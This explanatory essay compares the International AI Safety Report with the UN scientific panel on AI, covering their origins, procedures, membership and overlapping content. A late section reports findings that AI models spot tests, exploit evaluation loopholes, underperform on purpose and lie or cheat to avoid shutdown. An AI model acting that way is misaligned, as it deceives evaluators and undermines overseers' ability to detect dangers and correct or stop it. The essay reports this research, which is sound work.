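# The International AI Safety Report as a precursor to the UN scientific panel on AI

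## What is the International AI Safety Report, and how did the UN come to set up its own panel?

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) is a series of scientific assessments of advanced artificial intelligence. About 100 experts contribute to each full edition, and some 30 governments nominate advisers. The British government started the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since then. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) is a body of 40 experts with a similar task and a broader subject. The United Nations General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025, and the Panel's members elected Bengio as one of two co-chairs in March 2026.

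Both bodies read the research on AI, judge how strong the evidence is, and tell governments what scientists know and where they disagree. Neither recommends policies. The Safety Report's interim edition appeared in May 2024, more than two years before the UN Panel's first report in July 2026. But advisers to the UN had called for regular assessments of AI five months before that interim edition, so the order of publication does not show which body learned from the other.

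### How the Safety Report is made

Britain, as host of the summit, commissioned the report from Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He also belonged to the UN's own Scientific Advisory Board, according to the UK government's notice about the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures dated 1 February 2024, gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, down to the wording. The chair also appoints a separate group of senior advisers to guide the writers. These rules cover only the first report, which the government planned in two instalments, and they require a review before any later one.

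The 2026 edition gives the fullest account of the drafting. A team of more than 30 people, under the lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, writes the chapters, and outside specialists read early versions. A consolidated draft then goes to the senior advisers, companies, civil society groups, and the Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the industry reviewers, so firms whose systems the report assesses see a draft before publication. The writers and the chair take up reviewers' comments only "where appropriate", and they decide what is appropriate.

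Each edition credits its writers jointly with "full discretion" over the content, but the 2024 procedures give the chair the final say. The two are compatible as long as the chair and the writers agree.

Governments give their views on the report through its Expert Advisory Panel. The original rules provided for 31 nominees from the participants in the Bletchley summit and one from the UN. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, had also joined the panel by the first full edition. The nominees include academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials, such as Canada's chief science advisor, Mona Nemer. The UN nominated Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, whose office now coordinates the secretariat of the UN Panel.

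The Expert Advisory Panel should meet at least twice for each report, with Bengio as chair, to comment on drafts. He and the secretariat try to bring the members to agreement, and if they fail, he decides. The members then see a near-final text, and anyone who still disagrees can ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix. A government's nominee can therefore record an objection but cannot remove text. The interim edition had a page headed "Differing views". The contents lists of the two later editions show no such page, but those editions may have recorded dissent in footnotes.

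A secretariat handles the day-to-day work, which includes helping to recruit the writers, collecting the Expert Advisory Panel's comments and coordinating the edits that follow. It is based at Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that has since become the AI Security Institute, and at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. The British government therefore has a large role in running the project, and the scientists' independence depends on it keeping an agreement. Bengio, in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), called it important that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for them. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settle on a long-term international home, but a year later the same two institutes were still running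 it.

The International AI Safety Report synthesises existing research and includes no new experiments. Because the field moves quickly, its writers may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. Under the report's procedures, they must state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and stay neutral on policy. On future progress, for example, some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely, and the writers of the interim edition presented both views without choosing between them.

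### The three editions

The interim edition, under the older title *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, drew on 75 experts and came out in May 2024 for an AI summit in Seoul. The government had planned the first full edition for the last quarter of 2024, but it came out in January 2025, ahead of the next summit in Paris. It drew on 96 experts. The second full edition drew on more than 100 and came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

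All three deal with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind popular chatbots. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) divides the subject into three questions: what these systems can do, what risks they pose, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks. The second question includes whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, how much AI helps hackers, how it will affect jobs, and whether people could lose control of it. The third includes whether tests before release can reliably find dangerous abilities. The report mentions the benefits of AI but does not fully assess them.

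Yearly publication is slow for this subject. Work on the first full edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI released early results for its o3 model, which did markedly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

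For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, partly so that the report would complement the new UN Panel. The 2025 edition named 30 nominating countries, among them the United States, and an American lawyer from the Department of Commerce was still on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025. The 2026 edition does not name the United States. The word "including" introduces its list, so the omission does not prove a withdrawal, but the list does name all 29 of the other countries from 2025.

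### How the UN arrived at its panel

The UN process began on 26 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, when Secretary-General António Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) to recommend how the world should govern AI. He had proposed such a body in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation. The Advisory Body had a 12-month term and, by the UN's count, 39 members from 33 countries, all serving in their personal capacity.

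The Advisory Body published an interim report on 21 December 2023 that proposed seven functions for international AI governance. The United Nations' announcement that day, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), mentions regular assessment of the state of AI and its trajectory as one of the tasks. At that point the Safety Report had been commissioned and had a chair, but it had no published procedures and no text.

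The final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), followed in September. Its first recommendation was to give the function to an independent international scientific panel, which would publish a yearly report on the capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties of AI. The Advisory Body also wanted quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and occasional reports on new risks. It suggested that the panel have 30 to 50 members and run for an initial three to five years. The interim edition of the Safety Report was already out, and the Advisory Body named it among the efforts that a UN panel should build on.

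The Advisory Body wanted a UN institution because existing international AI initiatives left out most countries. It looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the declaration signed at Bletchley Park. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were party to none. The Advisory Body saw similar gaps in efforts to reach a common scientific understanding of AI, where a few countries could decide what an assessment covers and who pays for it. Regardless of the quality of its science, the Safety Report was open to that objection because its nominees came from some 30 countries and its secretariat was in a British ministry's institute.

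Governments took up the proposal almost at once. On 22 September 2024, at the UN's Summit of the Future, they adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement among UN member states on digital technology. They committed to creating, within the UN, the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would meet with companies, researchers and civil society. The Compact calls for the panel to draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks", but names none of them. It left the panel's size, the choice of its members and its products to further negotiation, and asked for one developed and one developing country to lead the talks.

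In November 2024, the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, appointed the Spanish and Costa Rican ambassadors to the UN, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to co-facilitate the consultations on the panel, and the two held the first one on 17 January 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025). The first full edition of the Safety Report came out later that month, so delegates could consult it for nearly the whole negotiation.

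The talks took about seven months. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists three weeks in February for written submissions from organisations, an outline at the end of that month, and a first complete draft on 19 March. Delegates went through that draft five times between 1 April and 12 May. Four revisions followed, the last on 17 July. The timetable does not show what the delegates argued about, but five readings and four revisions of a text that came to four pages suggest that they did not agree at once.

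On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's catalogue. The resolution provides for a panel of 40 members who serve three-year terms and produce a yearly report that is policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, meaning that it informs policy choices without recommending any. The Panel presents this report at the Global Dialogue, which meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue covers military uses of AI.

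Filling the seats took another six months. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel reports that an open call in September and October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres recommended 40 names to the Assembly. The consensus broke in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US delegate called the selection "nontransparent" and, as the Inquirer reported, refused to "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes could influence. The Assembly appointed all 40 candidates.

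The 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Panel's first publication, a *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), appeared four months later, in the same month as the first full Global Dialogue in Geneva. One of the members, Hoda Heidari, had helped to write the first two editions of the Safety Report. Gill's office runs the Panel's secretariat with staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The UN does not direct the scientific work, or review or approve the findings.

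| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | UK government, on a mandate from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 | UN General Assembly, by resolution 79/325 of August 2025 |
| Participating countries | About 30 nominate advisers, as do the EU, the OECD and the UN | All UN member states, through the General Assembly; the 40 members serve in their personal capacity, with at most two of any nationality |
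| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Scope | General-purpose AI: capabilities, risks and risk management; since 2026 only "emerging risks" | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general, outside the military domain |
| Frequency | Roughly yearly: January 2025 and February 2026, after an interim edition in May 2024 | One report a year, with thematic briefs if the Panel wants them |
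| Who approves the text | The chair, after comments from the Expert Advisory Panel | The Panel itself, without UN review |

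## Was the report taken as a model for the panel?

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI did not list the Safety Report among the precedents for its proposed scientific panel on AI. Its final report proposes the panel in paragraphs 91 to 99 and names four precedents there: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) and the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research. The Advisory Body thought these could provide inspiration, but that none suited AI perfectly and the UN should not copy any of them directly.

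The Safety Report appears only in paragraph 99(d), which deals with partners. The Advisory Body advised the panel to "partner with and build on" the research of the OECD, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (a grouping of 28 countries and the EU) and other processes, such as the recent report commissioned by the United Kingdom. A footnote gives the report's title. The executive summary repeats two of the precedents, the IPCC and UNSCEAR, and two of the partners, the OECD and the Global Partnership, but omits the Safety Report.

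Paragraph 99(d) does not show whether the Advisory Body's members also learned how to organise an assessment from the Safety Report. All four precedents are standing institutions. The interim edition was four months old and came from a project with a one-year mandate, so advisers looking for institutional precedents could have left it out whatever they thought of its procedures. They may also have had a political reason. They were arguing that initiatives outside the UN excluded most countries, so a British-commissioned report would have been an awkward model to cite. The Advisory Body gave no reason, so this is only an inference.

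The Advisory Body named precedents for two features of the panel. It wanted members to be chosen through a mix of government nominations and self-nominations, much as the UN had chosen the Advisory Body. It also compared the panel's link to a policy dialogue with the IPCC's link to the UN climate conferences. It wanted the panel's findings to be independent, but named no source for that idea.

### How the older panels involve governments

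The older panels differ most in how much power governments have over the text. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues compared three of them in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. They did not treat the Antarctic committee as a model. It belongs to the non-governmental International Science Council.

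Governments have the most control at the IPCC, where representatives of 195 member states approve each report's summary for policymakers line by line. Its scientists work in groups on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and the ways to limit it, and they rely on peer-reviewed literature. The process typically takes five to seven years. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes that a leading AI research conference take on similar work, counts six assessment reports in 37 years. Governments that have approved every line of a summary cannot easily disown it, and its findings pass directly into national and international policy. But critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise.

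IPBES gives its scientists more freedom than the IPCC does. Member states help set an assessment's objectives, scope and outline, and later approve the summary, though usually in less detail than at the IPCC. Working groups form and dissolve as needed. Besides academic research, they may use indigenous and local knowledge, government reports and publications by non-profit groups, if they judge these relevant and credible. Pouget and colleagues thought that this flexibility had made IPBES less consistent and less relevant to policy.

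The General Assembly appoints UNSCEAR, a committee of scientists with seats for 31 countries, to study the levels and effects of ionising radiation. Governments supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but they do not approve the text. The committee reports directly to the Assembly, which gives the reports legitimacy by acknowledging them in resolutions. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this would work as well for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, and UNSCEAR does not address the technology's economic benefits or set safety standards. AI changes quickly and is tied to economic and security interests.

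The Safety Report's procedure is closest to UNSCEAR's, because governments' nominees comment on drafts but cannot block them. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the nominees' contribution as "technical feedback only". The report's rules on sources are closer to those of IPBES, since they allow writers to cite work that has not been peer reviewed. Its most unusual feature is that the chair has the final say, a power that none of the three older bodies gives to a single person.

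The UN Panel did not copy this feature. Its 40 members have to agree among themselves, and Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that this pushes a text towards the centre (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary*, 2026). In other respects the Panel resembles UNSCEAR at least as much as it resembles the Safety Report, because the Assembly appoints the experts and governments do not approve what they write. Scientists control the text in both the Panel and the Safety Report, but this is weak evidence that one copied the other, because the Advisory Body had already named UNSCEAR, an older UN committee that works in the same way.

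### What reviewers made of the Safety Report

Pouget and colleagues also appraised the Safety Report itself, while governments were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact. Their paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop, where participants spoke on condition of non-attribution, and was published on 27 August. The 24 authors did not all agree with every point. Two of them, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, are listed in the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, so the appraisal does not come entirely from outsiders.

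They called the interim edition the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks of advanced AI. They thought it gave a sober account of those risks and acknowledged the main uncertainties and debates, although its writers had little time and few resources. They praised the range of institutions, regions and disciplines among the writers, and the chance for governments' nominees to comment and dissent. They also thought the project had benefited greatly from the expertise of its secretariat at Britain's AI Safety Institute, and that the UN would find this expertise difficult to match.

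The paper describes four limits. The interim edition covered only advanced, general-purpose AI, leaving out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already have large effects on societies. It dealt with risks, while many countries and companies care at least as much about benefits. Only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part, and the British government alone had set the procedures. The writers used only published sources and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data or to consider views from the public.

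Ireland's nominee had made a complaint related to the second limit, the focus on risk, in a short published dissent that called the report's general tone "excessively negative". Ireland is a rich country with a seat on the Expert Advisory Panel, so this unease was not confined to countries without a seat.

A UN body could avoid the first three limits by choosing a broader subject and admitting more countries. Limited access to data is harder to avoid, because AI companies hold much of the latest evidence and a UN panel would depend on them too. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' data and anonymize it before publication, and they thought AI safety institutes were well placed to do this.

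Despite their praise, they advised the UN to build a different process, like the IPCC's, in which governments help produce the report. They wanted a separate body to continue the Safety Report's work. They thought a purely scientific process inside the UN might dilute the discussion of AI's risks and waste the UN's main advantage, its universal membership. They admitted that an IPCC for AI might be too ambitious, since similar efforts have not matched the IPCC's influence and intergovernmental institutions are increasingly gridlocked.

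### Speed against representation

The best argument for the Safety Report as a model was its speed. The interim edition came out six months after Britain commissioned it, while an IPCC-style cycle that began on the same day would have ended in late 2028 at the earliest. The project also brought together experts from rival countries. Contributors to the interim edition came from 30 countries, including China, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the UK. *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024), a commentary from the London policy institute Chatham House, cites the interim edition alongside the IPCC as evidence that scientists can work together where governments disagree.

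The Safety Report did not prove that a UN panel could work as fast. The Chatham House commentary describes the report as "apparently" developed by consensus, but finishing a text in six months is easier when one person makes the final decisions than when 40 people must agree or 195 governments must approve each line. The UN Panel did finish its preliminary report in about five months, but Ressa described moments of "hair-tearing frustration", and Bengio said the report could not be comprehensive in the time available.

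The case against using the Safety Report as a model was about representation. Opponents could cite the Advisory Body's count of 118 countries that were party to none of seven international AI initiatives. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 group of large economies, ministerial statements from the Global Partnership and from the G7 group of rich democracies, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Membership in the European Union or the African Union did not by itself make a country a party.

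| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven | Members of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |
| All | 118 | 193 |

The figure of 118 is based on seven initiatives that are political agreements rather than scientific assessments. Only two of them, the summit declarations, belong to the process that produced the Safety Report, so the figure does not measure participation in the report. Still, the report has a similar gap in participation. Of the 30 countries that could nominate members to Bengio's Expert Advisory Panel, three are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and three are Latin American (Brazil, Chile and Mexico), which leaves 51 of the UN's 54 African members without a nominee.

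The Advisory Body accepted that some selectivity was understandable while countries were still experimenting with AI governance, but objected that the choice of participants also affects the choice of topics. Among the subjects that major initiatives neglected, it listed access to computing power, the governance of training data, help for countries with little AI expertise, and discrimination against marginalised groups. This criticism applies only partly to the interim Safety Report. In his blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio listed bias and the "AI Divide" between countries among the risks the report covered. But the scientists discussed these as risks, within a scope that the British government had proposed before most countries had any say.

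The need for representation is a strong argument against copying the way Britain set up the report, but a much weaker one against copying the report's working method. The UN could let scientists write a yearly report, limit governments to commenting on it, and still open the panel's membership to every country.

### What Bengio and governments said

The British government and Bengio both cited the IPCC as a model. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, proposed a "truly global expert panel" on 26 October 2023, the day Guterres appointed the Advisory Body, and wanted it to take inspiration from the IPCC (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). A week later he repeated the comparison and said that the project had Guterres's support (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Bengio described the interim edition as inspired by the IPCC, and his institute, Mila,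 said the same of the first full edition (*Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*, 2025).

The IPCC is an acknowledged influence on the Safety Report, and the UN's advisers named it as one of the precedents for their panel. The idea of summarising existing research for governments without recommending policies could have come from the IPCC in both cases. The IPCC's best-known procedure, approval by governments, was not used for the Safety Report.

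British officials expected their report to influence the UN through its findings rather than as a model for the panel. In the chair's statement from Bletchley, *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), the UK government promised that the analysis would inform the Advisory Body's work. In *PM meeting with Secretary-General of the United Nations António Guterres* (2023), from the same day, the government said it hoped the analysis would also inform the recommendations due in 2024.

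Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, was a little more cautious, saying that the planned report "can play an important role in informing" the Advisory Body. He gave that body a separate first task of examining models of technology governance that had worked in the past. The Safety Report did not yet exist, so it could not be one of them. The Advisory Body's final report of 2024 likewise treats older institutions as precedents and the Safety Report as a source.

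The idea of using the Safety Report's organisers, and not only its findings, came up during the negotiations on the UN Panel. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested four working groups, with Britain's AI Safety Institute as vice-chair of the one on capabilities and risks because it had experience of organising the Safety Report. This would also make it easier to merge the two reports if governments wanted that.

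For the panel as a whole, however, Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 member states, which would approve the yearly report and could change its wording by a two-thirds majority. They presented this as a faster alternative to the IPCC's consensus, and took the idea of a council from the UN's agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy. Any council member could also add a footnote of dissent. The Safety Report's rules allow much the same, but Morse and colleagues compared their footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties.

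*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for international cooperation, lists the planned UN panel and the continuation of the Safety Report as two promising ways to build scientific consensus. It does not present either as a model for the other.

Bengio came closest to linking the Safety Report and the UN Panel at a public discussion in February 2026, a few days after his appointment to the Panel. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), he said that the kind of scientific synthesis "we want for the UN panel" was also what he and his colleagues had sought for the Report. He added that the Panel's global membership and its roots in the UN were important. At the same event, Soumya Swaminathan, a former chief scientist of the World Health Organization, compared the Panel to the IPCC. The General Assembly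 had settled the Panel's mandate six months earlier, so Bengio's remark is better evidence of how he hoped the Panel would work than of why governments designed it as they did.

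## Do the two assessments duplicate each other?

The two assessments overlap a good deal. The UN Panel's first report touches on all eight risks in the Safety Report's 2026 edition, usually more briefly, and adds subjects the Safety Report leaves out, such as agriculture, schools and children's rights. The risk of overlap was clear before the Panel existed. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed a way for the UN and a second organisation to divide the work. In early 2025, a business federation and a Washington policy analyst warned the UN's negotiators against repeating work that others were already doing.

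### The two-track proposal

Pouget and colleagues wanted assessments of AI to be fast, technically deep, broad in subject and acceptable to governments everywhere. They doubted that any single organisation could do all of this. They thought a narrow report on the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, including China, France and poorer countries. A broad report would take longer and give governments more to argue about, and Britain and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

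They saw a similar conflict between good science and political acceptance. Because much of the evidence is proprietary or has not been peer reviewed, competent scientists have to vet each source and need the freedom to do so. Governments accept findings more readily when they have helped write them, but their involvement slows the work and can distort the results, especially when writers have to estimate how likely a future scenario is.

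Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. Scientists and governments would write the UN's report together, over a cycle of several years, and it would cover the benefits and risks of AI. It was advised to concentrate on issues that need international coordination and to avoid topics that other international processes already cover. Independent academics would write the other report, at least once a year, on the risks of advanced AI alone. Governments might endorse its list of questions but would not help draft the report, which would leave the writers free to attempt forecasts. The second report would continue the Safety Report's work with more countries, more kinds of data, and a permanent home and budget.

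*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, repeated the proposal and stressed that time was short. According to the post, the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, while some people in the AI industry expected human-level AI within three years.

Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts for the annual report. They used "robustness" to mean the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

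| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The network of AI safety institutes was the obvious successor, because Britain's institute already ran the Safety Report's secretariat. But only ten countries and the EU had committed to founding such institutes, fewer than had launched the Safety Report at Bletchley, and nobody knew whether China would found one or whether the others would welcome it. The OECD had long produced yearly technical reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, but it had a reputation as a club of rich nations, and its 38 members generally decide by consensus. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies,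 was less politically contentious, but much of its funding is tied to individual projects, and it might have less influence over companies than a body with ties to governments. The Council has the most "strong" ratings in the table, but Pouget and colleagues called the ratings initial indications and did not choose among the candidates.

They advised against the UN hosting the annual report because they doubted that it could match a dedicated organisation's technical depth, and thought that running a political process alongside a scientific one could compromise the scientists' independence. But they conceded that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most workable choice. Their advice to make the UN's report intergovernmental therefore depended on someone else continuing the scientific report.

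To coordinate the two reports, Pouget and colleagues suggested a memorandum of understanding in which the UN would formally request the annual report as an input to its own work. The two organisations could also give each other observer seats, hold joint events, and share advisers and staff. Pouget and colleagues warned against much closer ties. If the annual report had to wait for a UN decision, it would come out late, and pressure to harmonise the findings could compromise its writers' independence. The UN should not rely on the annual report as its only source on advanced AI, because countries that had no part in it might then reject the UN's conclusions.

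They also thought a good outside report could influence the UN without any formal tie. Their example was the 2006 Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and the UN later used widely.

### Warnings about duplication

Ryan Nabil's *United Nations Consultation on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) argued for a limited UN role. Nabil, who directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington but wrote that the opinions were his own, told the negotiators that duplication would waste scarce UN resources. He said the Panel should keep to subjects that existing initiatives served poorly and where the UN had an advantage. He also suggested a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate with outside bodies such as the OECD.

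The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, commented on the first full draft of the resolution and wanted it to make clear that the Panel would do no new research. Under the ICC's proposed wording, the Panel would "synthesize, distil and collate" other bodies' findings, and the ICC gave the OECD and the AI safety institutes as examples. The ICC also asked how the Panel would work with the scientific panel of the EU's AI Office, since the two might duplicate each other's work or reach conflicting conclusions.

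Neither submission names the Safety Report, so they are only indirect evidence of concern that the Panel would duplicate it. The ICC's wording would have covered the Report in practice, because a safety institute houses the Report's secretariat. That wording would also have tied the Panel closely to institutions run mostly by rich countries, despite the UN advisers' complaint about exclusion. The mandate that governments adopted does limit the Panel to synthesising and analysing existing research.

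Governments addressed overlap in general terms in the Global Digital Compact, where they asked for a panel that would draw on existing initiatives. They have since supported both bodies without publicly explaining, at least in the reports, how the two fit together. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 Safety Report, and neither mentioned the UN Panel. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Those subjects belong more to the Panel's report than to the Safety Report.

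### The two reports of 2026

Governments did not adopt the two-track proposal. They gave the UN Panel much the same design that Pouget and colleagues had recommended for the other report, with independent scientists, yearly publication and no government approval of the text. The Safety Report also continued. Because scientists lead both reports, the two have to differ mainly in subject matter to avoid duplication.

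| | Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Capabilities, eight emerging risks and risk management | Seven domains, covering opportunities as well as risks |
| Pages before the references | 156 | 46 |
| Latest evidence | Published before December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Benefits of AI | Acknowledged briefly | Main subject of one domain, with examples in others |

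The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page lists the seven domains as AI science; applications in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. General-purpose systems are the Safety Report's only topic, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also describes them as "the main topic" of its own report, although the list of domains looks very different from the Safety Report's contents.

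Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, environmental impact and copyright from the 2026 Safety Report. The Panel's members took up the first three but mentioned copyright only in passing.

The division is reversed for biological weapons, which the Safety Report covers in more detail. It has about seven pages on biological and chemical risks, and describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The Panel's members cover this subject mainly in a list of evidence gaps. They think that AI is lowering the expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk is still poorly understood. Their mandate excludes the military side of the subject.

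Both reports cover cyberattacks, but the second has newer evidence. The Panel's members describe Anthropic's Mythos model, which found many unknown software flaws in the spring of 2026, after the Safety Report's cut-off. They also report that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, made 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, as it began to use advanced models. When the field changes this quickly, a second report five months later can be useful even if it repeats the first one's topics.

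The two assessments differ most in how they treat benefits. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge uses in healthcare, research and education but concentrate on risks, as can also be seen in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The Panel's members examine when the benefits appear. They describe a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, in which an ordinary chatbot improved performance on mathematics practice by 48% and a tutoring system that gave guided hints improved it by 127%. In a later assessment, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those without AI, while the guided system had reduced this harm. Nothing in the Safety Report's contents list corresponds to this material on schools.

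The Panel's report covers seven domains in 46 pages, which limits its depth. The Panel's members wrote it in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Pouget and colleagues had feared that a UN report would be slow, but they were thinking mainly of one that governments helped to write. Their doubt about technical depth has proved better founded so far, though this report is only preliminary and later ones may go deeper.

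Both reports cite work that has not been peer reviewed, and the Panel's 386 references also include news articles and company documents. The 2026 Safety Report appears twice in that list, and the Panel cites it in seven places. It is the Panel's only source for the claim that assurance of AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. The Panel also cites it for a central idea in both reports, the "evidence dilemma", which is that policymakers who wait for firm evidence may act too late.

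Despite these citations, each project has been described as the first of its kind. The University of Cape Town Libraries' notice *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) quotes a description of the 2025 edition as the "world's first comprehensive synthesis" of research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. The Panel calls itself "the first global scientific body on AI" and its report the first of its kind. The two claims are compatible if "global" refers to a mandate from all UN members and the Panel's novelty lies in its breadth. If the Panel meant that it had produced the first international scientific assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, it would be wrong by two years.

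### Deceptive AI in both reports

Both texts discuss AI systems that mislead the people testing them. In the Safety Report's summary, Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. They discuss this under loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They add that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks. The report's main text has eight pages on loss of control.

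The UN Panel's members make the same point about tests, warning that a model that recognises one could hide dangerous abilities by performing badly on purpose, either because a person told it to or by its own choice. They define deception as systematically misleading humans or other agents about the system's knowledge, plans or capabilities, and describe it as "increasingly observed in practice". They mention models that lied and cheated to avoid being shut down, and in their summary, they describe similar behaviour in laboratory settings. They write that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and they do not repeat the Safety Report's assurance about current systems.

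The Panel's paragraph on deception cites only a 2024 survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues. Better evidence may exist, but that survey is too old to show that deception was increasing in 2026. When the report came out, Bengio spoke of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" and said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

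An official who read both reports would therefore learn much the same thing twice, but the February report contains a reassurance that is missing from the July one, with no explanation. The statements do not contradict each other, but the difference is a mild version of the problem the ICC had raised, and it arose between two bodies that have a chair in common.

### Who serves on both

At least five of the UN Panel's 40 members have also worked on the Safety Report. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Bengio and Hoda Heidari, who helped write earlier editions; Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, both senior advisers to the 2026 edition; and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's Expert Advisory Panel in July 2025.

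Bengio has the final say over the Safety Report, but at the UN he has to win the support of Ressa and 38 other members. His double role makes it easier to divide the subjects sensibly, and Pouget and colleagues had recommended shared experts as one of the links. But governments should be careful about treating the two reports as independent confirmation of each other, because when the Panel cites the Safety Report, it is relying on a source over which one of its own co-chairs had the final say.

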